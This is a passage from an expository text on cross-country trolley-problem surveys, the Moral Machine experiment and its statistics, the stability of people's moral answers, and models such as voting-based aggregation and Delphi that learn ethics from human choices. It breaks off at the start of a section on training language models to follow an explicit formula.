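*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) examines whether people in different places rank the cases alike. Between 2017 and 2019, 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website answered the switch, loop and footbridge cases, presented in random order and in one of ten languages. For each case, visitors saw pictures of the two outcomes and the question "What should the man in blue do?"

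On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The ranking was the same in all 42 countries. Each visitor saw the cases in random order, so an order effect like the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman found would not produce this ranking by itself.

Countries differed much more in how willing people were to sacrifice one person to save others than in how they ranked the cases. People in the United States were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Willingness was higher in countries with higher relational mobility, where people can more easily replace old friends and partners with new ones (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge). Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy,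 which is a more serious problem in a society where new friends are hard to find. They acknowledge that researchers have shown this loss of trust only in Western countries, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

The website's visitors were not typical of their countries either. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. That may help explain why half of them would push the man, when everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him was impermissible. However, *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a horticultural community in Nicaragua.

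In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the man's death is the means of rescue and the agent has to push him with his own hands. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, separated intention from personal force by repeating a 2009 American experiment in 45 countries. Personal force affected judgements in every group of countries. In the United States and other Western countries, its effect also depended on whether the harm was intended, but Bago and colleagues could not establish this for the Eastern and Southern groups. They found no strong link between a country's individualism and its participants' verdicts.

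People almost everywhere judge the footbridge case more harshly than the switch case, and part of that gap is a response to physical contact, which few people defend as morally important when asked directly. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, participants rated pushing someone worst, at an average of 5.3, compared with 4.5 for dropping someone by lever and 3.7 for turning the trolley. Replacing the push with a lever thus removed half of the gap. Yet about 60% of the same participants said that harming someone face to face is morally the same as harming them less directly, and among the rest, more said it was better than said it was worse. People all over the world may share this reaction to contact, but its stability is not evidence that it is right.

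### The same question on another day

A stable average also tells us little about whether individuals give stable answers. The 51% on the footbridge could mean that 51 people in every hundred would always push and 49 never would. It could also mean that each person has a 51% chance of pushing every time they are asked. In that case, about half would change their answer when asked again, but the national average would stay the same. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by asking the same people more than once.

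In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The questions were about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, so nobody had to harm anyone. People changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. In the second of the two studies, the rate was under 1% on pairs with a clear answer. Most of the instability was therefore in controversial cases, which designers of trolley tests are also likely to choose.

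When 288 adults, nearly all of them British, rated six trolley-type dilemmas twice about a week apart, on average 14% of the ratings for each dilemma crossed the scale's midpoint. Changing a rating is reasonable if the person has thought of a better argument, but there was little sign of that. People whose ratings had changed in the second week were more likely than others to change them again in the third. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a case.

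In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that the causes of such changes differ between people. Some participants simplified their reasoning over the sessions, for example by considering fewer features of each patient. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps with their attention or the time of day. Averaging several sessions would help with random variation, but if a person's view had really changed, it would mix their old opinion with the new one.

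### Approving of a car and not buying it

People also seem inconsistent about self-driving cars. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, most people approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they were reluctant to buy one. In one survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when people judged morality, 50 when they said what they would like other cars to do, and 33 when they said what they would buy.

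These answers do not contradict each other. A person can consistently believe that an act would be right and not want to be the one it harms, just as someone can approve of a tax and hope to avoid it. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that "people recognised what the moral thing to do is in this situation" but did not want to put themselves in such a car. The moral judgement also held up fairly well when people imagined a family member in the car with them. They approved of the sacrifice less than people who imagined riding alone, but their average rating was still above the midpoint. If their moral view were inconsistent, it should have reversed in that case, so self-interest is the better explanation. Thomson's later argument about self-sacrifice might count against this attitude, but it would show a moral failing rather than a contradiction.

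Self-interest explains people's answers about regulation less fully. Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when a car could save ten people. In another survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. People may have been protecting themselves, or they may have admired the sacrifice but thought the state should not demand it. All these figures come from Americans paid 25 cents to answer questions about cars they could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such attitudes may not last.

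### Training and grading a machine on people's answers

A developer who wants to train a model on human answers must first choose the question, because "Which act is more moral?" and "Which car would you buy?" would teach the model different things. Differences between the two sets of answers would not be just random error. Once the question is fixed, a larger sample gives a more accurate average if people vary at random, but it doesn't remove order effects. If every participant reads the footbridge case first, even a million participants will rate the switch case more harshly than if they had read it first. The developer therefore has to randomise the order and record it. Reducing the answers to a majority label also loses information, because a 51% majority for pushing the man and a unanimous vote both become "push".

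Random variation also limits how well any model can predict what people will say. Suppose each person gives their usual answer to a hard case 90% of the time. Two of their answers will then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is near the top of the range for the kidney cases. A model that repeated everyone's answers from one session would match 82% of their answers in the next. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would match 90%, and no model could reliably do better without information about what makes people's answers vary. A score of 88% on such cases could therefore be close to the best possible, though on clear cases it would be poor. Without repeated answers from the same people, a tester can't tell how much of the error comes from the model.

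The ranking of the three cases is a much safer standard for grading a model than the percentages are. A model that approved of the footbridge push more readily than the switch would differ from the average response in all 42 countries, whereas one that approved of the push 30% of the time might differ only from young, educated men who visit websites about self-driving cars. Even the ranking shows only what people think, and it probably includes a reaction to physical contact that many of them would not endorse.

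It may be better to ask people which features of a case matter than to ask for verdicts. Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* found no effect of framing on such judgements. Dabbagh does not find the result fully satisfying, and one study cannot establish that these judgements are generally stable. But a tester needs them to decide which changes to a case should not change the verdict.

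A model makes an error if its verdict on whether an action is permissible changes with the order in which cases are presented, even though people's judgements shift with the order too. A model trained to imitate people closely could learn their order effects along with their opinions. This inconsistency would then raise its score for agreement with people.

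## What did the Moral Machine measure?

The 42-country comparison of the switch, loop and footbridge cases came from a side feature of the Moral Machine website. In the site's main mode, visitors judged crashes in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody has to die. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices. Awad and colleagues needed far more answers than an ordinary survey collects because they wanted to measure, for many countries at once, how strongly people responded to nine attributes of a crash.

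### How the site made a dilemma

A visitor saw two drawings. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed the other group. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. A written description appeared only if the visitor asked for it.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes of the victims (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each attribute. The other was a random mixture. The software drew the victims from a set of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male athlete, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

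To make an age dilemma with two characters on each side, the software might pair a girl with a woman and a man with an elderly man. It put the younger of each pair on one side, so the girl and the man faced the woman and the elderly man. Both sides had the same number of people and the same mix of genders. In a number dilemma, both sides had the same characters, but one side also had one to four extra.

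The software then set the other three attributes at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, crossing illegally or using a crossing without signals. Awad and colleagues counted 1,421,927 ways to fill the two sides and 18 arrangements of each, which makes about 26 million dilemmas.

The two outcomes in each of these dilemmas differ in more than one way, so a single choice can't show whether a visitor cared about the girl's age or just disliked swerving. Comparing many choices makes it possible to distinguish the two reasons, because the younger group is in the car's path about as often as the older one.

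### From choices to an average effect

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the probability that people spare a group when one of its attributes changes. For age, it is

AMCE = average over situations of [P(spare the group if young) − P(spare the group if old)]

Suppose that 20 people each choose between a child and an elderly person, with these invented results:

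| Who dies if the car stays on course | Choices | Spare the child | Spare the elderly person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| The elderly person | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The AMCE for being young is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. The same choices give an effect for staying on course. Staying saves the elderly person in the first row, where 4 people chose to stay, and the child in the second, where 9 did. So 13 of the 20 choices were to stay and 7 were to swerve, and the AMCE for staying is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

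The average age effect of 0.5 matches neither row, and it depends on how often the designers show each situation. If they had shown the first row's situation three times as often as the second's and pooled the answers, the same views would have produced an effect of (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.35. The Moral Machine did show crossings without signals more often than the others, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this. Equal weights are a sensible convention, but they don't reproduce the mix of situations on real roads.

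The calculation assumes that earlier dilemmas do not influence a visitor's answer, which looks doubtful given the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. Awad and colleagues checked this assumption by estimating every effect separately for each of the 13 positions in a session. The differences were small and never changed an effect's direction, and the same was true when they compared the left and right sides of the screen. Earlier dilemmas may still have influenced individual answers, but each visitor saw a random series, so opposing influences would largely cancel out in the average.

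### What visitors chose

The original article shows most of the nine effects only as bars in a chart, but *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists them as numbers. Visitors had to spare exactly one of the two groups, so the share of choices that spared the preferred group is approximately (1 + AMCE) / 2.

| Visitors tended to spare | AMCE | Approximate share of choices |
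|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

About a fifth of the Moral Machine choices between humans and pets spared the pets, which is less surprising given who some of the humans were. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that visitors who had to choose between a criminal and a dog spared the criminal only 37% to 50% of the time, depending on the crossing signal. They spared a homeless person over a dog 61% to 79% of the time. In a separate experiment with similar dilemmas, participants spared the criminal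 63% to 68% of the time, so whether most people spare the criminal or the dog depends on who is answering.

The ranking of the nine attributes depends partly on the design. For example, the site tested status by comparing executives with homeless people, and comparing executives with ordinary adults might have produced a smaller effect. The site also always compared unlike groups, such as women with men. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that if half the dilemmas had compared like with like, the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large. Saying that people responded more to the ages they saw than to the genders they saw is therefore safer than saying that age matters four times as much as gender.

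To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and measured how far each country's nine effects were from the average across countries. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar countries and groups of countries, which produced three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
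- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence

The preferences for sparing young people and people of higher status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also showed a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and lawful over unlawful pedestrians were about equally strong everywhere.

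Countries differed much more in the strength of these preferences than in their direction. The national effects for age were mostly between about 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.4 people still spare the younger group in 70% of their choices. The project's website can make the differences look larger because it rescales every preference so that the weakest country gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for sparing the larger group as 0.68 for the United States, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries on the site, not that Japanese visitors ignored group size.

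### What an average hides

An AMCE of 0.5 for age could come from very different populations. As with the 51% on the footbridge, people might each answer consistently but disagree with one another, or everyone might answer partly at random. Or half might always spare the child while the other half think age is irrelevant and choose at random.

The Moral Machine's data make it hard to tell these populations apart. With 26 million possible dilemmas, visitors almost never saw the same one twice, so the data contain hardly any repeated answers of the kind that Boerstler and colleagues collected for kidney patients. The huge sample gives a precise estimate of the average age effect, with a standard error of only 0.0008, but that precision doesn't show how much people agreed.

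The average can even favour the group that most people would not. Suppose that 60% of visitors slightly favour women, sparing them in 55% of gender dilemmas, while the other 40% favour men and spare women in only 20%. Women would be spared in 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 41% of the choices, and the AMCE would be 0.18 in favour of men.

A small effect may also reflect a weak preference that nearly everyone shares. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain about one attribute at a time. When respondents had to choose, 87.7% said that cars should save women over men, and 96.1% that cars should save children over elderly people. The corresponding shares of choices on the Moral Machine were about 56% and 75%. The samples and questions differed, but part of the gap probably arises because the Moral Machine's dilemmas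 varied other attributes too. Someone who would save women, other things being equal, may decide a dilemma by the traffic signal instead.

These ambiguities carry over to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each model by the distance between its nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and the human ones, so a model could score well by matching the averages while answering erratically.

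### What if people can ask for equal treatment?

Bigman and Gray objected mainly that the Moral Machine never let anyone say that a car should ignore a victim's age or gender. In their first study, they therefore gave some respondents a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. In a second study with other respondents, they reworded that option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

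| Attribute | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status.

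In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first wording mentioned killing in every option except equal treatment. One could equally describe that option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. With the second, more neutral wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. A majority still chose it for age, so the wording explains only part of the result.

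Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could ignore it. If everyone had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. That is true, but someone can believe that cars should not weigh age and still save the child when forced to pick. The two-option format cannot record that belief or Taurek's preference for flipping a coin.

Their best evidence came from an unpublished part of the original experiment. After finishing a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, younger people and lawful pedestrians remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment, which fits the small effects in the main data. Status was the exception, because visitors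 had spared executives over homeless people in about two thirds of their choices but most often set the slider to treat the two alike. Awad and colleagues concluded that the choices may show an implicit bias that visitors would not want anyone to act on.

For gender, fitness and status, the two teams largely agree that people do not want cars to discriminate. They disagree mainly about age, and neither method settles that dispute. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also note that "equally" could mean either that the car ignores who the people are or that it chooses at random. If it chose at random between a larger and a smaller group, the larger group would die half the time. Almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to save fewer people,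 so the 39.7% who chose equality for numbers probably did not mean that the car should choose at random.

Bigman and Gray imagine that the site had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would infer that people want racist cars. The same reasoning applies to social status. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) notes that the site represented "social value" by identifying people as doctors, businesspeople, homeless people or criminals. Visitors could see each person's status in the drawings, but a car could at best infer it from camera images of clothes and surroundings. Awad and colleagues say that they neither endorse valuing some people above others nor want cars to discriminate on these grounds.

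### Who answered, and what they knew

The people who judged the car crashes, like those who answered the three classic trolley cases, chose to visit the website and were mostly young, educated and male. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting assumes that visitors answer as other people of the same age, gender, income and education would, and they may not. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results are more reassuring, because their samples came close to representing the American and British populations and produced much the same pattern of preferences. There is no similar check for most of the other countries.

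The preference for pedestrians also depends on which role people imagine themselves in. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people who imagined being the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing. The difference narrowed as the number of pedestrians grew, but mostly persisted. An effect of 0.10 among people looking at a drawing from outside may therefore be a poor guide to what pedestrians or passengers would accept on the road.

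Visitors also knew exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, and it limits what anyone can infer about risk. Suppose a car can either kill one person for certain or expose five people to a 20% risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and the Moral Machine data don't show which option visitors would prefer.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, reply that simple cases are the only way to isolate a preference, and that similar trade-offs arise in ordinary driving. When a car is between a truck and a cyclist, its software determines how much room to leave each, and over millions of miles this affects who dies. They imagine two programs that would each reduce 100 deaths to 20. Under the first, 15 passengers and 5 cyclists die, and under the second, 1 passenger and 19 cyclists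 die. The example shows why public opinion about risk might matter, but the Moral Machine did not measure it. Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not solve this version of the problem, and describe the data as a starting point for studying it.

### From preferences to policy

The harshest critics objected mainly to how the measurements might be used. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about cars, morality and the law, and attacks the idea of finding out what the public prefers and programming cars to do it. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) also objected to using the experiment for policy. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues on philosophical grounds that adding up facts about what people prefer does not show what a car ought to do, especially if some of the preferences come from prejudice.

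Awad and colleagues answer that they never wanted to settle ethics by referendum. They would leave regulation to policy experts, who could use public preferences to break a tie or could reject them and explain why. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team's article in Behavioral Scientist, calls this role for public preferences "modest yet valuable". The original Moral Machine article was less consistent, which gave critics some grounds for seeing the project as a plan to program cars by popular vote. It warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, but it also called the three strongest preferences building blocks for a universal machine ethics and expressed hope for machines that would "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

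The modest role is much easier to defend, but it needs data that predict how the public would react to a rule. The evidence is fairly good on the number of people, since visitors' choices, the sliders and Bigman and Gray's second study all favour saving more lives. It is less clear on age. A German ethics commission had proposed forbidding distinctions based on personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash when a car following such a rule sacrificed children. They may be right, since people who have to choose a victim usually choose the older one. But most of Bigman and Gray's respondents said they wanted cars to ignore age, so the public might object just as strongly to a car that deliberately killed someone for being old.

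## What happens when a moral rule is learned from people's choices?

Few real crashes will match one of the Moral Machine's drawings, so a developer who wants a car to follow public opinion has to fit a model to people's choices and use it to predict what they would choose in new cases. Researchers built several such models between 2017 and 2021. Most used the Moral Machine's crashes, and one, called Delphi, used written judgements about everyday life. Fitting a model removes some of the inconsistency in people's answers, but it can also hide disagreement between people.

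### From choices to weights

The simplest models give each outcome a score, called its utility, by adding up weighted features:

u(outcome) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x counts something about the people the outcome would save, such as the number of children, and each w is the weight of that feature. Keeling's formula for reasons has the same additive form, but here the weights come from data. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, turn the difference between two utilities into a probability:

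P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

In an invented example, a rule adds 0.5 for each person saved, adds another 1.0 if that person is a child, and subtracts 0.4 if that person is crossing on red. The car would save a girl who is crossing on red if it swerved, or two men who are crossing legally if it stayed on course.

u(swerve) = 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.1

u(stay) = 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 0.525

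The model therefore predicts an almost even split. If the crossing had no signal, the girl's penalty would disappear and the probability would rise to 0.62. To fit the model, the software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

A formula like this passes several consistency tests automatically. It contains no words, so rewording can't affect it, and a group has the same utility on either side of the screen. Utilities are ordinary numbers, so ranking groups by them can't produce a cycle. But the formula can fail a test of group size. If the penalty for crossing on red were 0.6, each extra adult who crossed on red would lower the group's utility by 0.1, and the model would be less likely to save three such people than two.

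### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system for a car that has run out of technical ways to avoid a crash and gets no answer from the law. It has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 visitors.
2. **Learn each voter's weights.** For each visitor, the software finds 23 weights that best explain that person's choices. They cover the site's 20 characters, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
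3. **Summarise.** The software averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set, because a car with a split second to act can't consult every voter's model.
4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to work out what voters would prefer among the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

In the last step, the car only has to compare a few sums. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the weights are averaged, the outcome with the highest utility wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets some mild conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike, and an option must never lose because somebody ranked it higher. Because the comparison doesn't take into account how close the vote was, a car using the invented weights above as the averages would save the girl every time, even though the model predicts that 47 or 48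 people in every hundred would choose the two men.

To test the averaging step, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the option chosen by the averaged model with the winner of a vote among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that the average is a good substitute for the separate models, but it doesn't show whether those models are right about the voters. The researchers couldn't check that directly, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have decided together.

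The individual models may be inaccurate because visitors made only about 14 choices each, and many different sets of 23 weights can explain 14 choices equally well. In a simulation with 20 features and known preferences, learning from 30 choices per voter identified the right winner only 74.6% of the time. People also change their answers to hard cases from one week to the next. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average, though errors that most visitors share would remain. They also point to a Pittsburgh food charity that used the same approach. Many of its voters answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

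### Borrowing from the group

To learn more from a few answers, Kim and colleagues first replaced the characters with 18 more abstract features, such as "young", "female" or "doctor". The same weight for being young then applies to both a girl and a boy, so a choice about one is also evidence about the other.

They then used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that individuals' weights vary around the average for their group, such as a country. It estimates the group and individual weights together. If someone has made only a few choices, their estimated weights are close to the group's, and further choices can move them away. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together, so if people who strongly favour saving infants usually favour saving pregnant women too, evidence about one preference helps to estimate the other.

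Kim and colleagues trained the model on each visitor's first eight choices and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added visitors, up to 128. When they estimated each person's weights separately, adding visitors didn't help. In another sample, from the United States, people took longer over the dilemmas for which the model predicted a nearly even split, which suggests that those dilemmas were harder. The disadvantage of estimating a person's weights partly from other people's choices is that someone with unusual views will look more conventional than they are until they have answered enough questions.

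### What the simple formula misses

An additive formula can be wrong no matter how much data it is fitted to. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths looked for such errors by fitting two models to about 15 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. One was an additive formula, and the other was a neural network that could combine the features in any way. They then examined the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most.

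Some of the visitors' actual choices are hard to believe, so comparing the formula with them directly could be misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 answers favoured killing four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise, but chance alone can hardly explain it. A recording fault or one person clicking repeatedly seems more likely. The network, which had learned from the similar cases, predicted 17% for this dilemma.

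The comparison exposed a serious mistake in the formula. Its penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve could together outweigh the extra weight it gave to a person over an animal. In one dilemma, the formula predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill a person who was crossing illegally rather than swerve into an animal, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

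A subtler mistake involved children. Suppose the car must hit either a girl or an old woman, and an identical adult woman is then added to each side. In an additive formula the two adults cancel out, so the choice should stay the same. People treated the two dilemmas alike when the girl was crossing legally. But when she was crossing illegally, they were less willing to save her side if the adult was with her, probably because people excuse a child for ignoring the signal but not an adult. A new experiment found this effect in three of the four comparisons where the researchers had predicted it. This supports Kagan's warning about additive reasoning, so a tester who assumed additivity would wrongly call these people inconsistent.

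Four rounds of such corrections raised the formula's accuracy in predicting choices from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time, because people who saw the same dilemma often disagreed. Most of the formula's remaining errors therefore come from this disagreement, and no formula based only on the dilemma could avoid them.

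### When the majority goes round in a circle

Disagreement causes a further problem when a machine has to turn many opinions into one decision. Suppose a car must kill one 20-year-old, two 45-year-olds or three 70-year-olds, and three voters rank these outcomes:

| Voter | Rule | Least bad | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fewest deaths | One 20-year-old | Two 45-year-olds | Three 70-year-olds |
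| Ben | Protect anyone under 30, then fewest deaths | Two 45-year-olds | Three 70-year-olds | One 20-year-old |
| Carla | Fewest years of life lost, if everyone would live to 85 | Three 70-year-olds (45 years) | One 20-year-old (65 years) | Two 45-year-olds (80 years) |

Each voter is consistent, and an additive formula could represent each voter's rule, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ana and Carla would rather the car killed the 20-year-old than the 45-year-olds. Ana and Ben would rather it killed the 45-year-olds than the 70-year-olds, and Ben and Carla would rather it killed the 70-year-olds than the 20-year-old. Whatever the car does, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox, and the cycle is the same one that the machine with the thirty-year age rule produces.

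Noothigattu and colleagues' system avoids the cycle by averaging the voters' utilities before the vote. Suppose, for simplicity, that each voter's utilities are 3 for the least bad outcome, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the worst. All three outcomes then average 2, so they tie. If Carla's utilities were doubled, the averages would be 3 for killing the 70-year-olds, about 2.7 for killing the 20-year-old and about 2.3 for killing the 45-year-olds. The car would kill the 70-year-olds, although Ana and Ben would both rather it killed the 45-year-olds. If Ana's utilities were doubled instead, it would kill the 20-year-old.

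Carla's utilities could be larger simply because she answers more predictably. The model assumes the same amount of random variation for everyone, so steadier answers produce larger weights. Averaging therefore gives steadier voters more influence, which may be defensible but doesn't count everyone equally. The 98.2% agreement between the average and the full vote is not evidence against cycles, because a cycle needs at least three options.

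Averaging has an advantage when the options change. Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with 6 points to y's 5. But if u and v become unavailable, y wins by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind. They proved that such a reversal can't happen when the Borda count is applied to their averaged model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found that many other voting rules are stable in the same way. It left open how to stop people from benefiting by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

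Kim and colleagues avoid the cycle by leaving out aggregation. Their model would keep separate weights for Ana, Ben and Carla, so anyone could see that they disagree. But a developer who used the group's average weights to control a car would hide that disagreement again.

Pooling everyone's choices, as Agrawal and colleagues did, would produce a two-to-one majority for each pair of outcomes, and these majorities form a cycle. The additive formula can't represent a cycle, so its best fit would give the three outcomes equal utilities and predict an even split for each pair. The neural network takes both groups as input together, so it could learn all three majorities. The corrected formula could too, because its principle favouring the young over the old applies only when the other side is older. In this example, the models that describe the public more accurately can also give cyclic answers.

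### Delphi and the return of wording

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Delphi takes sentences as input, so the way someone describes an act can affect its answer. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong. It rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but not killing one to please a child. In these examples Delphi responds correctly to the change in description, since the purpose of the killing matters morally.

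The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. The crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans, so a high score shows agreement with them rather than with people in general.

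After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist answers and to approve of genocide. According to the Carnegie Council, a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Nautilus reported that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. A cyborg is still partly human, so the two phrases differ in meaning and these results don't show that rewording alone changed Delphi's answer.

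Jiang and colleagues tested a change in wording more systematically, combining 213 social groups with 38 human rights to make 8,094 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, but with only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. They suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. This isn't a clean invariance test either, because someone may deny that a group has a right in practice while believing that the group should have it.

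The critics' main objection was to the whole approach. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that a system's verdict on whether an act is wrong is a moral recommendation, even if its developers only meant to describe opinion. Conflicting judgements are useful for describing what people think, but a system of ethics can't include them all. Talat and colleagues add that averaging opinions cannot replace the debate through which people revise them. On this view, Delphi would be a poor moral guide even if it predicted the average opinion perfectly.

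Jiang and colleagues reply that publishing the judgements doesn't mean endorsing them. They accept that a model trained only on examples will absorb the crowd's shared prejudices. Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that general principles and particular judgements should be used to correct each other. They built a hybrid system that collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, on paraphrases of it and on its separate parts. It adds verdicts from ten written moral rules, then looks for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest logical constraints.

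The hybrid system addresses inconsistency between paraphrases, but it can't detect a prejudice that affects every paraphrase equally unless one of the written rules happens to cover it. Someone also has to choose those rules, so the system no longer learns its morality only from the crowd.

Delphi's training also reveals little about the principle behind its answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that nearly everyone would rank killing four people as worse than killing one. A model that gets this ranking right could be following a utilitarian principle, which judges acts by their results and might permit killing the one, or a principle that forbids killing whatever its results and so rules out both.

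### Training on a formula instead of a crowd

Researchers have since moved largely from specialised systems like Delphi to general-purpose language models. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, avoided crowd opinion altogether and trained a model to follow an explicit formula:

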